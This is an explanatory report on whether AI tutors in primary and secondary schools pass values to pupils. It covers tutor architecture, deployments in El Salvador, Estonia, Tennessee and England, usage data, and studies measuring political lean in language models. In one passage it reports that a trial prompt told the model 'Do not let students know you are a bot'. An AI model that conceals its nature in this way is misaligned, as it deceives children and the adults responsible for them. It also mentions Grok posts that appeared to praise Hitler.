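# Value Transmission Risks from AI Tutors in Primary and Secondary Education

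## What an AI tutor is and what it means to transmit values

An AI tutor is software that teaches a pupil through conversation. The pupil types a question or an attempted answer, and the program replies, often with a hint or a further question. Older teaching software chose from replies its makers had written in advance. Most AI tutors now use a language model, a program that a company has trained on large amounts of text, to write a new reply each time.

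Nobody writes an AI tutor's replies in advance, so nobody approves their moral and political slant before pupils read them. A tutor helping with an essay on zoos has to choose which considerations to put first and how to describe the animals' situation, and if the pupil asks for its opinion, it has to either give one or decline. The companies that train models, the vendors that adapt them and the governments that commission them all influence these choices. The worry is that pupils' own views could shift in the same direction and stay there. *The Ethics Engine* (Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, 2025), which presents software for giving language models psychological questionnaires, calls the moral influence of such systems on "developing minds" "entirely uncharted".

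### From the question to the reply

*An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (Happe, Fuchß et al., 2025) describes a small AI tutor built in Germany for an online programming course for pupils aged 14 to 16 and tried with 13 students and teachers. When a pupil types a question, the system first classifies it, for example as a request for help with a task or for clarification. It then searches the course files for relevant passages, which the developers have tagged as tasks, hints, explanations, misconceptions or solutions. It retrieves hints first if the question is about a task, and an explanation followed by an analogy if it is about a concept. Solutions are also tagged as not to be shown. Finally, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes a reply from the retrieved passages, the conversation so far and a few paragraphs of standing instructions.

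Different people supplied each of those ingredients, and each of them had room to put values in.

The bottom layer of an AI tutor is the base model. A company collects and filters a vast body of text and trains the model to predict what comes next in it. The values at this layer are mostly those of the people who wrote the text, and their balance depends on what the company gathered. A base model makes a poor tutor. Given a homework question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer, because worksheets list one question after another.

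Later training teaches the model to answer users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate replies, and the company adjusts the model towards the kind they preferred. *LearnLM* (2024), Google's account of adapting its Gemini models to teaching, describes using this method to make the models follow subtler teaching instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses a written set of principles called a "constitution". Fortune (2026) reported that the model critiques and revises its own answers by those principles during training. The values at this stage therefore come from raters and from the fairly small number of people who write the principles.

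Models do not always behave as those people write that they should. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists reasons why they fall short of it. Training lags behind the document and sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident. It cannot cover every situation, and what a model learned in one setting may carry over badly to another. Anthropic acknowledges similar problems with its constitution. A teacher can learn from these documents what the companies want, but researchers have to measure the dispositions a model actually has (its stable tendencies to favour certain judgements, framings or refusals).

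The vendor then writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the pupil types anything. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) includes the full prompt from a trial on Eedi's mathematics platform, which measured how well 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools solved problems after tutoring. Before each call to the model, the platform filled a template with the pupil's first name, year group, current question, wrong answer and predicted quiz score. The template set the tone (short, friendly, British English, no winking emoji) and the method (one question at a time, never give the answer). It also contained the line "Do not let students know you are a bot", and one of its sample replies to rude pupils reminded them that they were "speaking to a real person". This was partly true in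 the trial, since a human tutor read every draft and could edit or replace it before the pupil saw it. Without that tutor, the prompt writer's instructions would lead the model to mislead children about what they were talking to.

The model company decides how far a vendor can go. OpenAI ranks its own hard rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Most of its remaining guidance, including objectivity, is a default that explicit instructions can override, and a developer may steer a model's point of view within the safety limits. Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. *LearnLM* says that appropriate teaching behaviour varies between settings and is "best left to the developer or teacher to specify".

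Some tutors are little more than a prompt. OpenAI's study mode for ChatGPT began as custom instructions added to the ordinary model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company wrote them with teachers and other specialists and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Students can switch the mode off mid-conversation. Other vendors use more controls. Khan Academy, the American non-profit behind the tutor Khanmigo, wrote a prompt that makes the model ask questions and hold back the answer, according to its chief learning officer, DiCerbo. Khan Academy also lists fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), chat moderation and daily usage limits.

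Curriculum material is added last, and this is where teachers, publishers or ministries have input. The German programming course is called "Rettet die Bienen!" ("Save the bees!"), so it openly promotes concern for bees in its title. Restricting a tutor to course files considerably narrows the subjects it covers, but the model still determines the wording.

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) distinguishes purpose-designed tutors from general models that students use without any tutoring strategy. A pupil who takes homework to a general chatbot bypasses the vendor and the curriculum. Only the training and instructions from the company that made the chatbot shape how it responds, and the school chooses neither.

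### What counts as transmitting a value

Value transmission is a lasting change in a learner's moral or civic views toward those of the source, whether or not anyone intended it. An AI tutor's "views" here are the model's dispositions, as shaped by its prompt and course material, so the definition does not require software to believe anything. A tutor transmits a value if, for example, it reliably leads with animal suffering whenever zoos come up, and a pupil who has used it all year ends up more opposed to zoos than she would have been with a different tutor. It would not be transmission if she argued against zoos in one essay and had forgotten it by summer, or if the tutor irritated her into defending them. The definition also excludes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, because the pupil already held the views that agreement may harden.

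Factual errors are a different problem and are easier to catch. In the Eedi trial, the human tutors found five errors in the 3,617 messages that the model drafted. One draft, restating a pupil's answer, gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the supervising tutor changed it to 3. Any competent adult would make the same correction. The zoo tutor might never produce a false sentence, so it would pass an accuracy check. Some cases combine the two problems. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, looked at a Khanmigo activity in which pupils chat with simulated historical figures. It warned that the replies are speculation but could still influence how young learners see those people.

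Deliberate persuasion is defined by what someone is trying to do. If a vendor adds a line to a civics tutor's prompt asking for favourable treatment of the governing party's tax policy, that is persuasion even if no pupil changes her mind. It becomes transmission only if pupils' views change and stay changed. A tutor can also transmit a value without anyone trying to persuade. Company promises mostly address deliberate persuasion. OpenAI has committed never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but this commitment does not cover the civics tutor's vendor.

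Indoctrination leaves people closed to reasons that bear on their beliefs, though philosophers disagree about what defines it. Suppose a tutor convinces two pupils that eating meat is wrong. One can explain why, and hesitates when a classmate asks about people who live by hunting. The other takes the question as a sign that the classmate is a bad person and refuses to discuss it. Both pupils have acquired the tutor's value, but only the second shows signs of indoctrination.

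Companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends or partners, raise different concerns, such as dependence, distress and dangerous advice. A tutor can raise these concerns too, for example when a pupil tells it during a maths exercise that she is too anxious to sleep. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked German-speaking experts about emotional support in a Delphi study, a method in which a panel judges the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's results between rounds. Of the 17 who answered the last round, one preferred that the AI give the support itself, eight preferred that it recognise the stress and refer the learner to a human, and eight thought either could be appropriate, depending on context. A poor response from the tutor could affect the anxious pupil's wellbeing without changing her moral or civic views.

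### The values that schools already pass on

Children pick up values from every adult who teaches them, often because the adult means them to. Teachers insist on taking turns and owning up to mistakes. Textbooks present some people as admirable and leave others out, and families take children to church or on marches. Schools could hardly do their job without transmitting some values. The Eedi prompt also transmitted values, in ways few parents would object to. It supplied lines telling rude pupils to remember their manners and, if the rudeness continued, warning them that the tutor would inform their teacher.

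Experts do not agree that an AI tutor should keep values out, either. When Autenrieth asked the same 17 people to choose between active value transmission and neutrality, five preferred transmission, three preferred neutrality, and nine considered both important.

The hidden curriculum is what pupils learn from how a school works and speaks, rather than from its stated lessons. Philip W. Jackson coined the phrase in *Life in Classrooms* (1968) to describe the institutional expectations pupils have to master, and later writers used it to explain how schools reproduce differences of class and gender. A tutor has a hidden curriculum too. During the Eedi trial, the model tended to keep asking pupils to explain answers they had already got right. The human tutors kept stepping in because pupils were losing patience, and these changes of pace made up 44.3% of their edits. The mathematics was usually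 correct, but pupils learn different things about what it means to know something depending on whether a tutor accepts a right answer without reasons.

The useful comparison for an AI tutor is with the teacher or textbook that a pupil would otherwise have had. An AI tutor differs from them in some ways that matter for the transmission of values.

An AI tutor is a single source for many pupils. Over a school career, a child has dozens of teachers who disagree with one another, so their leanings partly cancel out. This doesn't happen if the same model runs the tutor in every subject and every year. A national textbook has the same reach, but anyone can read the whole book and object to a particular page, whereas nobody can read everything a tutor might tell pupils.

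The conversation is also private from other pupils, so no classmate hears the tutor's remarks or reacts to them. Adults may be able to read it. According to Common Sense Media, they can see every part of a pupil's exchange with Khanmigo. But they may not look, and a parent who read only one child's chats would miss a slant that shows only across thousands.

The people who shaped the dispositions of an AI tutor's underlying model work for a company outside the school. A parent can take a complaint about a teacher to the head, but the school may have no contract with that company because it gets the tutor through a separate vendor.

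The tutor can also change without notice. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that on 29 October 2026, some weeks into the school year in much of the world, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company dropped most of its style rules and admitted that its models did not yet fully follow the document. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the order of authority was the same, but the sections on "love humanity" and "be curious" were gone. OpenAI treated this as deleting style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a style, and in a tutor curiosity is hardly a matter of style either. The changes were public, but a teacher would have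 had to look for them, and because training lags behind the document, its date does not show when any particular tutor began to behave differently.

### Six links

None of these differences shows that AI tutors change what children value, or that it would be bad if they did. The worry depends on six separate claims, each of which could be false.

1. **Pupils use AI tutors enough.** A program that a child opens twice a term will not shape much.
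2. **Models have stable dispositions.** If a model's judgements flip with the wording of the question, it has nothing consistent to pass on.
3. **The dispositions show in lessons.** A lean that appears on a political questionnaire may never surface in help with fractions.
4. **Children give the tutor's words weight.** They might treat it as a calculator, or as one more adult to ignore.
5. **The effect lasts.** A view that a pupil takes up on Tuesday may be gone by the weekend.
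6. **The effect breaches a norm that schools should keep.** A tutor that leaves pupils slightly more polite has transmitted a value, and no one need mind.

Moderate confidence in each link can mean much lower confidence in the whole chain. Someone who gives each of the six links an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the chain about 26% (0.8 to the sixth power). The links are probably not independent, since a child who trusts a tutor may well use it more. Each link can also hold to a greater or lesser degree. A shift too small to notice in one pupil could matter across a country if every pupil shifted the same way, which is why it matters so much to the argument that many tutors share a single source.

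Researchers can in principle test the claims about use, dispositions, lessons, trust and duration. Whether an effect breaches a norm depends on what schools are for, which no experiment will settle. Preventing the outcome is easier than proving it, because a school only has to make any one of the claims false.

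## Where AI tutors are used and how much pupils use them

Elon Musk's company xAI (2025) announced in December that it would put its chatbot, Grok, into more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over the next two years, to teach more than a million pupils. Such announcements give the number of pupils who will have access to a tutor, but not how often they will talk to it or whether they will discuss anything on which people's values differ. Researchers who have measured the use of AI tutors in schools have mostly found that pupils talk to the tutors very little, and mainly about mathematics or reading. Far more pupils use general chatbots, but most evidence of this comes from surveys, which don't record what pupils talk about.

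### What governments have announced and what is running

By October 2026, El Salvador had AI tutors in about 1,000 schools, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). That is about a fifth of the number xAI announced. The programme began with ten schools in 2024 and aims to reach about 500,000 pupils, half of xAI's figure. In September, President Bukele promised to reach every public school within 18 months (Minero, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*, 2026). That would be March 2028, a few months after xAI's two-year period ends.

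It is unclear how many of these schools use Grok. *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) lists Grok and two other suppliers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, as partners in tools still under development. On 30 August Musk posted that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador", and Bukele replied that he would have news in a week (Martínez, *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*, 2026).

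A week later Bukele published test results in which pupils at 171 pilot schools scored close to the German and Swedish averages in reading, mathematics and science. But the pilot had been running for just over a year, so it started before the agreement with xAI. Bukele said the AI tutors should not get all the credit, since the schools had also received teacher training, materials and better connections. The government had picked schools that were ready and willing to take part, according to El Salvador in English's *Nayib Bukele* (2026). Test scores also do not measure how long pupils spent with a tutor or what they discussed.

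The money comes partly from a $501 million loan that the World Bank (2026) approved in March for a programme covering grades 2 to 11, mainly in reading and mathematics. The bank's press release does not mention xAI. xAI promised tutoring that follows the curriculum and said it would develop the system with the government, which leaves open who writes the system prompt. Parents might reasonably want to know, because earlier in 2025 xAI had to take down Grok posts that appeared to praise Hitler, as Newsday reported.

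Estonia's AI Leap programme, run jointly by the state and private companies, started in September 2025 with pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades. Estonia chose a general chatbot, ChatGPT Edu, which is a version of OpenAI's chatbot for schools and universities. Pupils can use it for any subject, including history essays and equations.

South Korea introduced AI textbooks for mathematics, English and computer science in March 2025. The textbooks adjusted exercises to each pupil, and some included a chatbot. The education ministry had planned to make them compulsory, but after objections it let schools decide whether to use them in the first year, and only about a third did. In August 2025 the National Assembly removed their legal status as textbooks, making them optional supplementary material.

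England's large deployment of AI tutors is still at the planning stage. In January 2026 the government announced that it wanted AI tutoring tools in schools by the end of 2027, for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils aged about 13 to 16. The Eedi mathematics trial was far smaller.

| Deployment | Pupils and subjects | Model, and who controls its settings | Announced | In use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
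| Khanmigo in Tennessee | Ages 11 to 14, remedial mathematics | OpenAI's model; Khan Academy writes the prompt | Two-year trial in 18 schools | Trial complete; pupils opened the tutor rarely |
| El Salvador | Grades 2 to 11, mainly reading and mathematics | Grok and other suppliers' tools; control of settings unclear | 5,000 schools, a million pupils | About 1,000 schools; Grok's share unclear |
| Estonia | Upper secondary, any subject | ChatGPT Edu; OpenAI and the national programme | All upper secondary pupils, in stages | Began in September 2025 with two grades |
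| England | Ages 13 to 15, mathematics (Eedi trial) | Google's LearnLM; Eedi wrote the prompt | Tools for up to 450,000 pupils by the end of 2027 | Small trials |
| South Korea | Selected grades; mathematics, English, computer science | Varied by publisher; the ministry approved each title | Compulsory textbooks | Optional supplementary material |

### The Tennessee trial

The best evidence on how much pupils use a school tutor comes from Hamilton County, Tennessee. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools there through the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. The pupils were in grades 6 to 8 and behind in mathematics, so they already had remedial sessions scheduled every day, lasting 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy's exercises,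 with Khanmigo available in a chat window. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and other mathematics software.

This design set aside time for pupils to use the software, which rules out the usual explanation for low use, that pupils have to find the time themselves. The software was also free, and a teacher was in the room.

Each term, scores on the district's mathematics test rose 1.3 national percentile ranks more in the Khanmigo grades than in the others. Over a school year, that is an effect size of about 0.06, or 6% of the standard deviation (the typical spread in pupils' scores). The effect was about 0.08 in the second year and too small to distinguish from zero in the first. These averages include pupils who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. For a pupil who took part throughout the second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimated an effect of 0.14.

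Khan Academy interpreted the 0.14 as the combined benefit of its exercises and Khanmigo over rival software. Oreopoulos and Low doubt that Khanmigo contributed much. They estimate a gain of 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice. Earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor found gains per hour of 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently, so the exercises alone could account for the whole gain.

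The message records from the second year make this more plausible. They cover 563 pupils and about 100,000 exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Of these pupils, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

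Most messages pupils sent to Khanmigo were short. Bare answers to its questions made up 39.4% of messages, and clicks on ready-made prompts another 24.2%. A further 12.6% were replies like "idk" or requests for the answer. One pupil who had already got the question wrong saw no point in working through it again. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The remaining 9.3% were unrelated to the task, such as requests for jokes, raps and essays.

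Off-task messages matter most here, because a tutor that discusses only fractions has few chances to take a moral or political position. Pupils sent an average of 0.9 messages per session, or roughly 160 each over the school year, of which about 15 were off-task. A minority of heavy users raised the average, so the typical pupil sent fewer. Khanmigo did not always go along with off-task requests. When one pupil asked for an essay on the history of pizza, it pointed to a separate writing tool.

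The trial covered one tutor and one subject in one county, and all the pupils were struggling with mathematics. Stronger pupils might ask more questions, or need the tutor even less. The records also can't show whether pupils gave short answers because they were bored or because the tutor's questions called for them.

### Other measured use

Other American figures are lower still. In June 2026 a Stanford research centre reported on an AI tutoring program that pupils were supposed to use for two 30-minute sessions a week. According to LA School Report, pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and about five in another. Over a 36-week school year, that adds up to about 72 minutes and three hours, respectively.

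Several states have paid for AI tutors but got less use than they expected, or have no clear evidence that pupils used them as much as expected. Indiana funded AI tutoring at 112 schools in 2023–24, and its education department found that pupils used the tools less than the schools had requested. The department partly blamed a rushed launch and late training, according to K-12 Dive. Iowa spent $3 million on Amira, a reading tutor for elementary schools, and Maryland began a two-year Khanmigo pilot in 2024–25.

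Adults can increase use a little. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment on a reading platform in American elementary schools in which human tutors encouraged pupils to use the software. This raised use but not achievement. They attribute pupils' reluctance to the fact that asking for help is a choice, which many avoid out of habit or because the effort comes now and the benefit later.

Three years after launching Khanmigo, Khan Academy's leaders admitted that it had been "a non-event" for most pupils and that many struggled to put their questions into words.

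### Four kinds of exposure

Pupils' exposure depends as much on what they and the model talk about as on how many minutes they use it. The content differs a good deal between a mathematics tutor, a tutor for history or civics, a general chatbot and material that a teacher has made with AI.

**Mathematics tutors** account for most of the detailed records of use, and they seem the least likely to transmit moral or political views. They still have a hidden curriculum, but a pupil who types "48" and gets a question about triangles in return learns little about morality or politics. Low use gives even the hidden curriculum few chances to influence pupils, though a single conversation could in principle change a pupil's mind.

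**History and civics tutors** would raise the most concern about value transmission, but none of the school deployments with measured use involved them. The tutors in Tennessee and the Eedi trial taught mathematics, and the Salvadoran loan prioritises reading and mathematics. Reading is an intermediate case, because a tutor that helps with comprehension may have to explain why a character lied or whether a rebel was right. If El Salvador's programme expands to every school, the reading lessons would deserve more attention than the arithmetic, particularly as they start with children of seven or eight.

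The exposure link looks strongest for **general chatbots**. A pupil can use one for any subject, including an essay on immigration or a debate speech on abortion. School bans, like those New York City and Los Angeles announced in September 2026, do not stop pupils from using chatbots at home.

The OECD asked 15-year-olds about AI in PISA 2025, the latest round of its international school survey. Across its member countries, which are mostly rich, 46% used chatbots to help them learn at least once a week, according to Estonian World's *Estonia remains among the world’s best education systems in PISA 2025*. About one in five used them for schoolwork almost daily, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

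In Estonia the weekly figure was 58%, and only 7% of pupils said they never or almost never used a chatbot for any of the schoolwork tasks in the survey. AI Leap does not explain this use, because Estonian pupils sat PISA in the spring of 2025, months before the programme began, and most of them were in a lower grade than the ones it started with.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers and their parents, 54% of those aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for schoolwork, according to Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork*. This was made up of 44% who used AI for only some of their work and 10% who relied on it more heavily. Pew's earlier figures, 13% in 2023 and 26% in 2024, covered only ChatGPT, so some of the apparent doubling since 2024 may come from a broader question.

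The 46% and 54% figures measure something different from the Tennessee records, so comparing them doesn't show that chatbots at home have succeeded where school tutors failed. If a survey had asked the Tennessee pupils whether they had ever used Khanmigo, 96% could truthfully have said yes. Questions about weekly use are better, but they still count a pupil who asks for one definition a week. The almost-daily figure is the most useful for judging exposure, and it shows that a minority of pupils are heavy users. None of these percentages measure what pupils use chatbots for, such as checking algebra or asking whether a war was just.

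They also describe teenagers only. Neither survey covers children in primary school, who might be more easily influenced.

Lessons in judging AI output may offer some protection, but the OECD found that pupils from better-off families reported such lessons more often.

**AI material can reach pupils through their teachers**, without pupils using AI themselves. In a poll by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation in April 2025, about six in ten American public-school teachers said they had used AI tools for work during the past school year. Of those, about eight in ten said the tools saved them time on tasks like making worksheets, quizzes and tests, according to Newsday. According to Careers News' *Generative AI and Schools requirements*, the OECD has cited evidence that AI cut lesson and resource planning time by 31% for secondary science teachers in England.

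A worksheet that a teacher makes with AI, on the causes of a famine for example, can also carry a slant. It goes to the whole class, including pupils who never use a chatbot, so counting only pupils' own conversations misses this exposure. But the teacher has usually had the chance to read the worksheet first, and anyone can check it afterwards, as with a textbook. It is harder to find out how much of it the model wrote and how much the teacher changed.

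### Whether use of school tutors will stay low

The case for ignoring school tutors depends heavily on pupils rarely opening them, and their makers are trying to increase use. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open by default soon after an exercise page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Khan Academy has since introduced a redesign that brings Khanmigo in throughout practice, but it came too late for the trial to measure its effect.

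Other designs depend less on pupils choosing to use the tutor. Eedi's platform automatically opened a chat when a pupil's answer revealed a misconception. In a separate experiment with one class in Hamilton County, Oreopoulos and colleagues varied whether pupils had to use an AI tutor after making a mistake. If a school required this, its pupils would talk to the tutor far more than pupils talked to Khanmigo, whatever they thought of it.

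Governments may have their own reasons to push the use of AI tutors. The World Bank pays out its loan to El Salvador as the country meets targets, and it rewards "effective use of technology", among other things.

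## The values a language model carries and how they are measured

An AI tutor can pass on a value only if its answers lean the same way across conversations. Researchers have tested language models for this consistency mostly by asking them about American politics. Most models lean left on these questions, and the lean largely persists when the questions are reworded. But the size of the lean, and sometimes its direction, depends on the type of test and the instructions given to the model. The researchers tested models and general chatbots, not tutoring products, so their results describe what a vendor starts with when building a tutor.

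### Where the leanings come from

Training text, human ratings, written principles and system prompts can each give a model a political leaning. To separate the effect of the text from that of later training, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested three open models before and after their makers trained them to answer users. The test used policy questions from a large American voter survey, and on its scale strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. Before the later training, two models scored near the centre and the third, Llama 3.1 70B, scored −1.7. Afterwards, all three scored around −2.75.

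So most of the political lean in two of the three models came from that training. The training also made the answers more uniform, whereas the base models had given a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative ones. But three models is a small sample, and base models are hard to question. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always picked the first answer listed.

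Written principles can push the other way. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits the company rewards in training. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions "alongside more progressive viewpoints". These traits are values too, since someone had to decide which disagreements the model should present from both sides.

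Anthropic also uses the system prompt of its Claude app to tell the model not to volunteer political opinions and to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. The company has found that this can make a substantial difference. But that prompt does not apply to a tutor built on Claude, and the tutor's vendor may configure the model to reflect the vendor's own values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

Models from many companies seem to share some leanings. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) had 16 models rate seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of American fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons. The models' ratings agreed with one another more than with those of trained human observers. The study also compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils went on to learn, and the choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the mismatch. Hardy and Kim suspect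 the cause is the text that all the models were trained on, which contains very few real lessons, although similar later training at different companies could have the same effect. A school that changes vendors because it dislikes a model's idea of good teaching may therefore get a new model with much the same idea.

A model trained to state no opinions still has to put some considerations first, as with the essay on zoos, and an audit of ChatGPT shows how this can slant its answers. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users asked the chatbot the same election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the November midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. But when users turned on the memory feature, which draws on their past conversations, the answers moved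 towards their own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, and attributed the shift to what the answers emphasised. The shift is tiny, and it is sycophancy rather than value transmission, but a tutor that keeps a record of each pupil could make the same kind of adjustment.

### Four ways to measure slant

The oldest method is the forced-choice questionnaire. Aldahoul and colleagues told each model to pretend to be an American voter and to say in a single word whether it supported or opposed a policy, for example on gun control. They asked 46 such questions, which 60,000 real voters had also answered. They then used a statistical method to find the single line along which the voters' answers differed most, and placed the models on it. They did something similar with 1,221 votes in Congress and 1,749 Supreme Court cases. This method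 lets readers see which people a model's answers resemble, but the situation is artificial, since hardly any pupils will ask a tutor to pretend to be a voter.

Other researchers let the model answer freely and then score the answer for slant. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from charged liberal to charged conservative. On family life, the neutral question is "Are young moms happy?" and the charged conservative one is about why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, by checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

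Anthropic's paired-prompt test gives a model the same request from opposite political sides, such as asking for help with the Democratic and then the Republican case on healthcare. A grading model checks whether the two replies are equally helpful. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points, the pair scores badly. This method avoids the hardest problem in measuring slant, which is deciding where the political centre is. But a model could write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when a pupil asks an ordinary question.

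The last method is to ask people whether a model's answers seem slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and a colleague put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge which way the replies leaned. On 18 of the questions, participants thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. That agreement is useful because people usually see more bias in answers they dislike. However, the method measures only what people notice, and these participants were adults who knew the answers might be slanted. A child doing homework may not notice a lean at all.

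### Whether the wording decides the answer

In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues published an influential objection to the questionnaires. Testers had been forcing models to pick from the options of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. When Röttger's team let the models answer in their own words, the models often took a different position, and small changes in wording also changed the result. A school can learn little about a tutor from a political lean that appears in only one format.

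Later researchers have answered part of this. Aldahoul and colleagues asked the survey questions in five other ways, such as telling the model to "imagine" instead of "pretend", or dropping the role altogether. They compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For the 33 models that took a side on at least half the questions in every version, kappa averaged about 0.7. They call the positions "essentially invariant" to the verb used, which slightly overstates the agreement. For a model that split its answers evenly between support and oppose, a kappa of 0.7 would mean that about 15% of the answers changed. The answers are still far too consistent for the lean to be an accident of wording. When the researchers asked models to answer "as an LLM", several stopped taking sides, but those that continued gave mostly the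 same answers.

The role a model is given affects its measured position more than the choice of verb does. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when it voted as a member of Congress and among the most liberal when it answered as a voter. Aldahoul and colleagues accept that a model has no single underlying ideology and describe their results as positions that models express in a given role. Nobody has placed models on these scales in the role of a patient tutor talking to a 12-year-old.

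Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos measure the variation. People answer a personality test differently when they are applying for a job, so psychologists ask about the same trait in many ways and look for what stays constant. Their software does this with language models, and also tells the models to answer in roles such as a progressive activist or a social conservative. How much a model's answers change between roles shows how easily a vendor's prompt could change them.

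Open answers and paired prompts avoid the forced format, but they produce thousands of replies to grade, and the grader is usually another model. Anthropic's main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. High agreement between models may reflect careful grading, or it may mean that they make the same errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded neutral and helpful but never did what the user had asked.

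### What the tests have found

In the voter survey, all the models that Aldahoul and colleagues placed on the scale fell on the Democratic side. Across models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties. Individual models could lean in opposite directions on different issues. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing.

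The models were also about as consistent as committed partisans. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1 and calculated the variance, which is 0 if every answer points the same way and 1 if they split evenly. Models averaged 0.60, strong partisans 0.61 and the median voter 0.79. A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of the answers fall on one side, compared with about 73% for the median voter. (Whether talking to such a model changes anyone's opinions is a separate matter, which the same researchers tested on adult voters.)

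The developers' own tests give a milder picture. Anthropic's evaluation used 1,350 pairs of prompts to measure even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with the system prompt that tells them to be balanced, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so the scores are not directly comparable. The evaluation also covered only single replies to short requests, whereas a tutoring session may run to dozens of turns. In 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Sonnet 5, performed similarly to its predecessors on prompts about bias.

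OpenAI found that its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted questions but became moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That figure is less reassuring than it looks because it includes responses such as recipes and code, whereas political bias would be possible in a much higher proportion of a history tutor's conversations.

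The Washington Post got stronger results when it tested chatbots for political bias in June 2026. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, gave as background an executive order requiring AI models to be politically neutral. The Post limited answers to 30 words. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and just one contained only right-leaning arguments. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%, as The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports. The word limit probably exaggerated the slant, since 30 words leave little room for two sides. But it can't account for all of the slant, because more than 90% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers included both sides within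 the same limit. AI tutors usually keep their messages short too, so this format may be closer to a lesson than a long essay is.

Even a company that wants a conservative model may not get one. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on Christian values and conservative principles. In the Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

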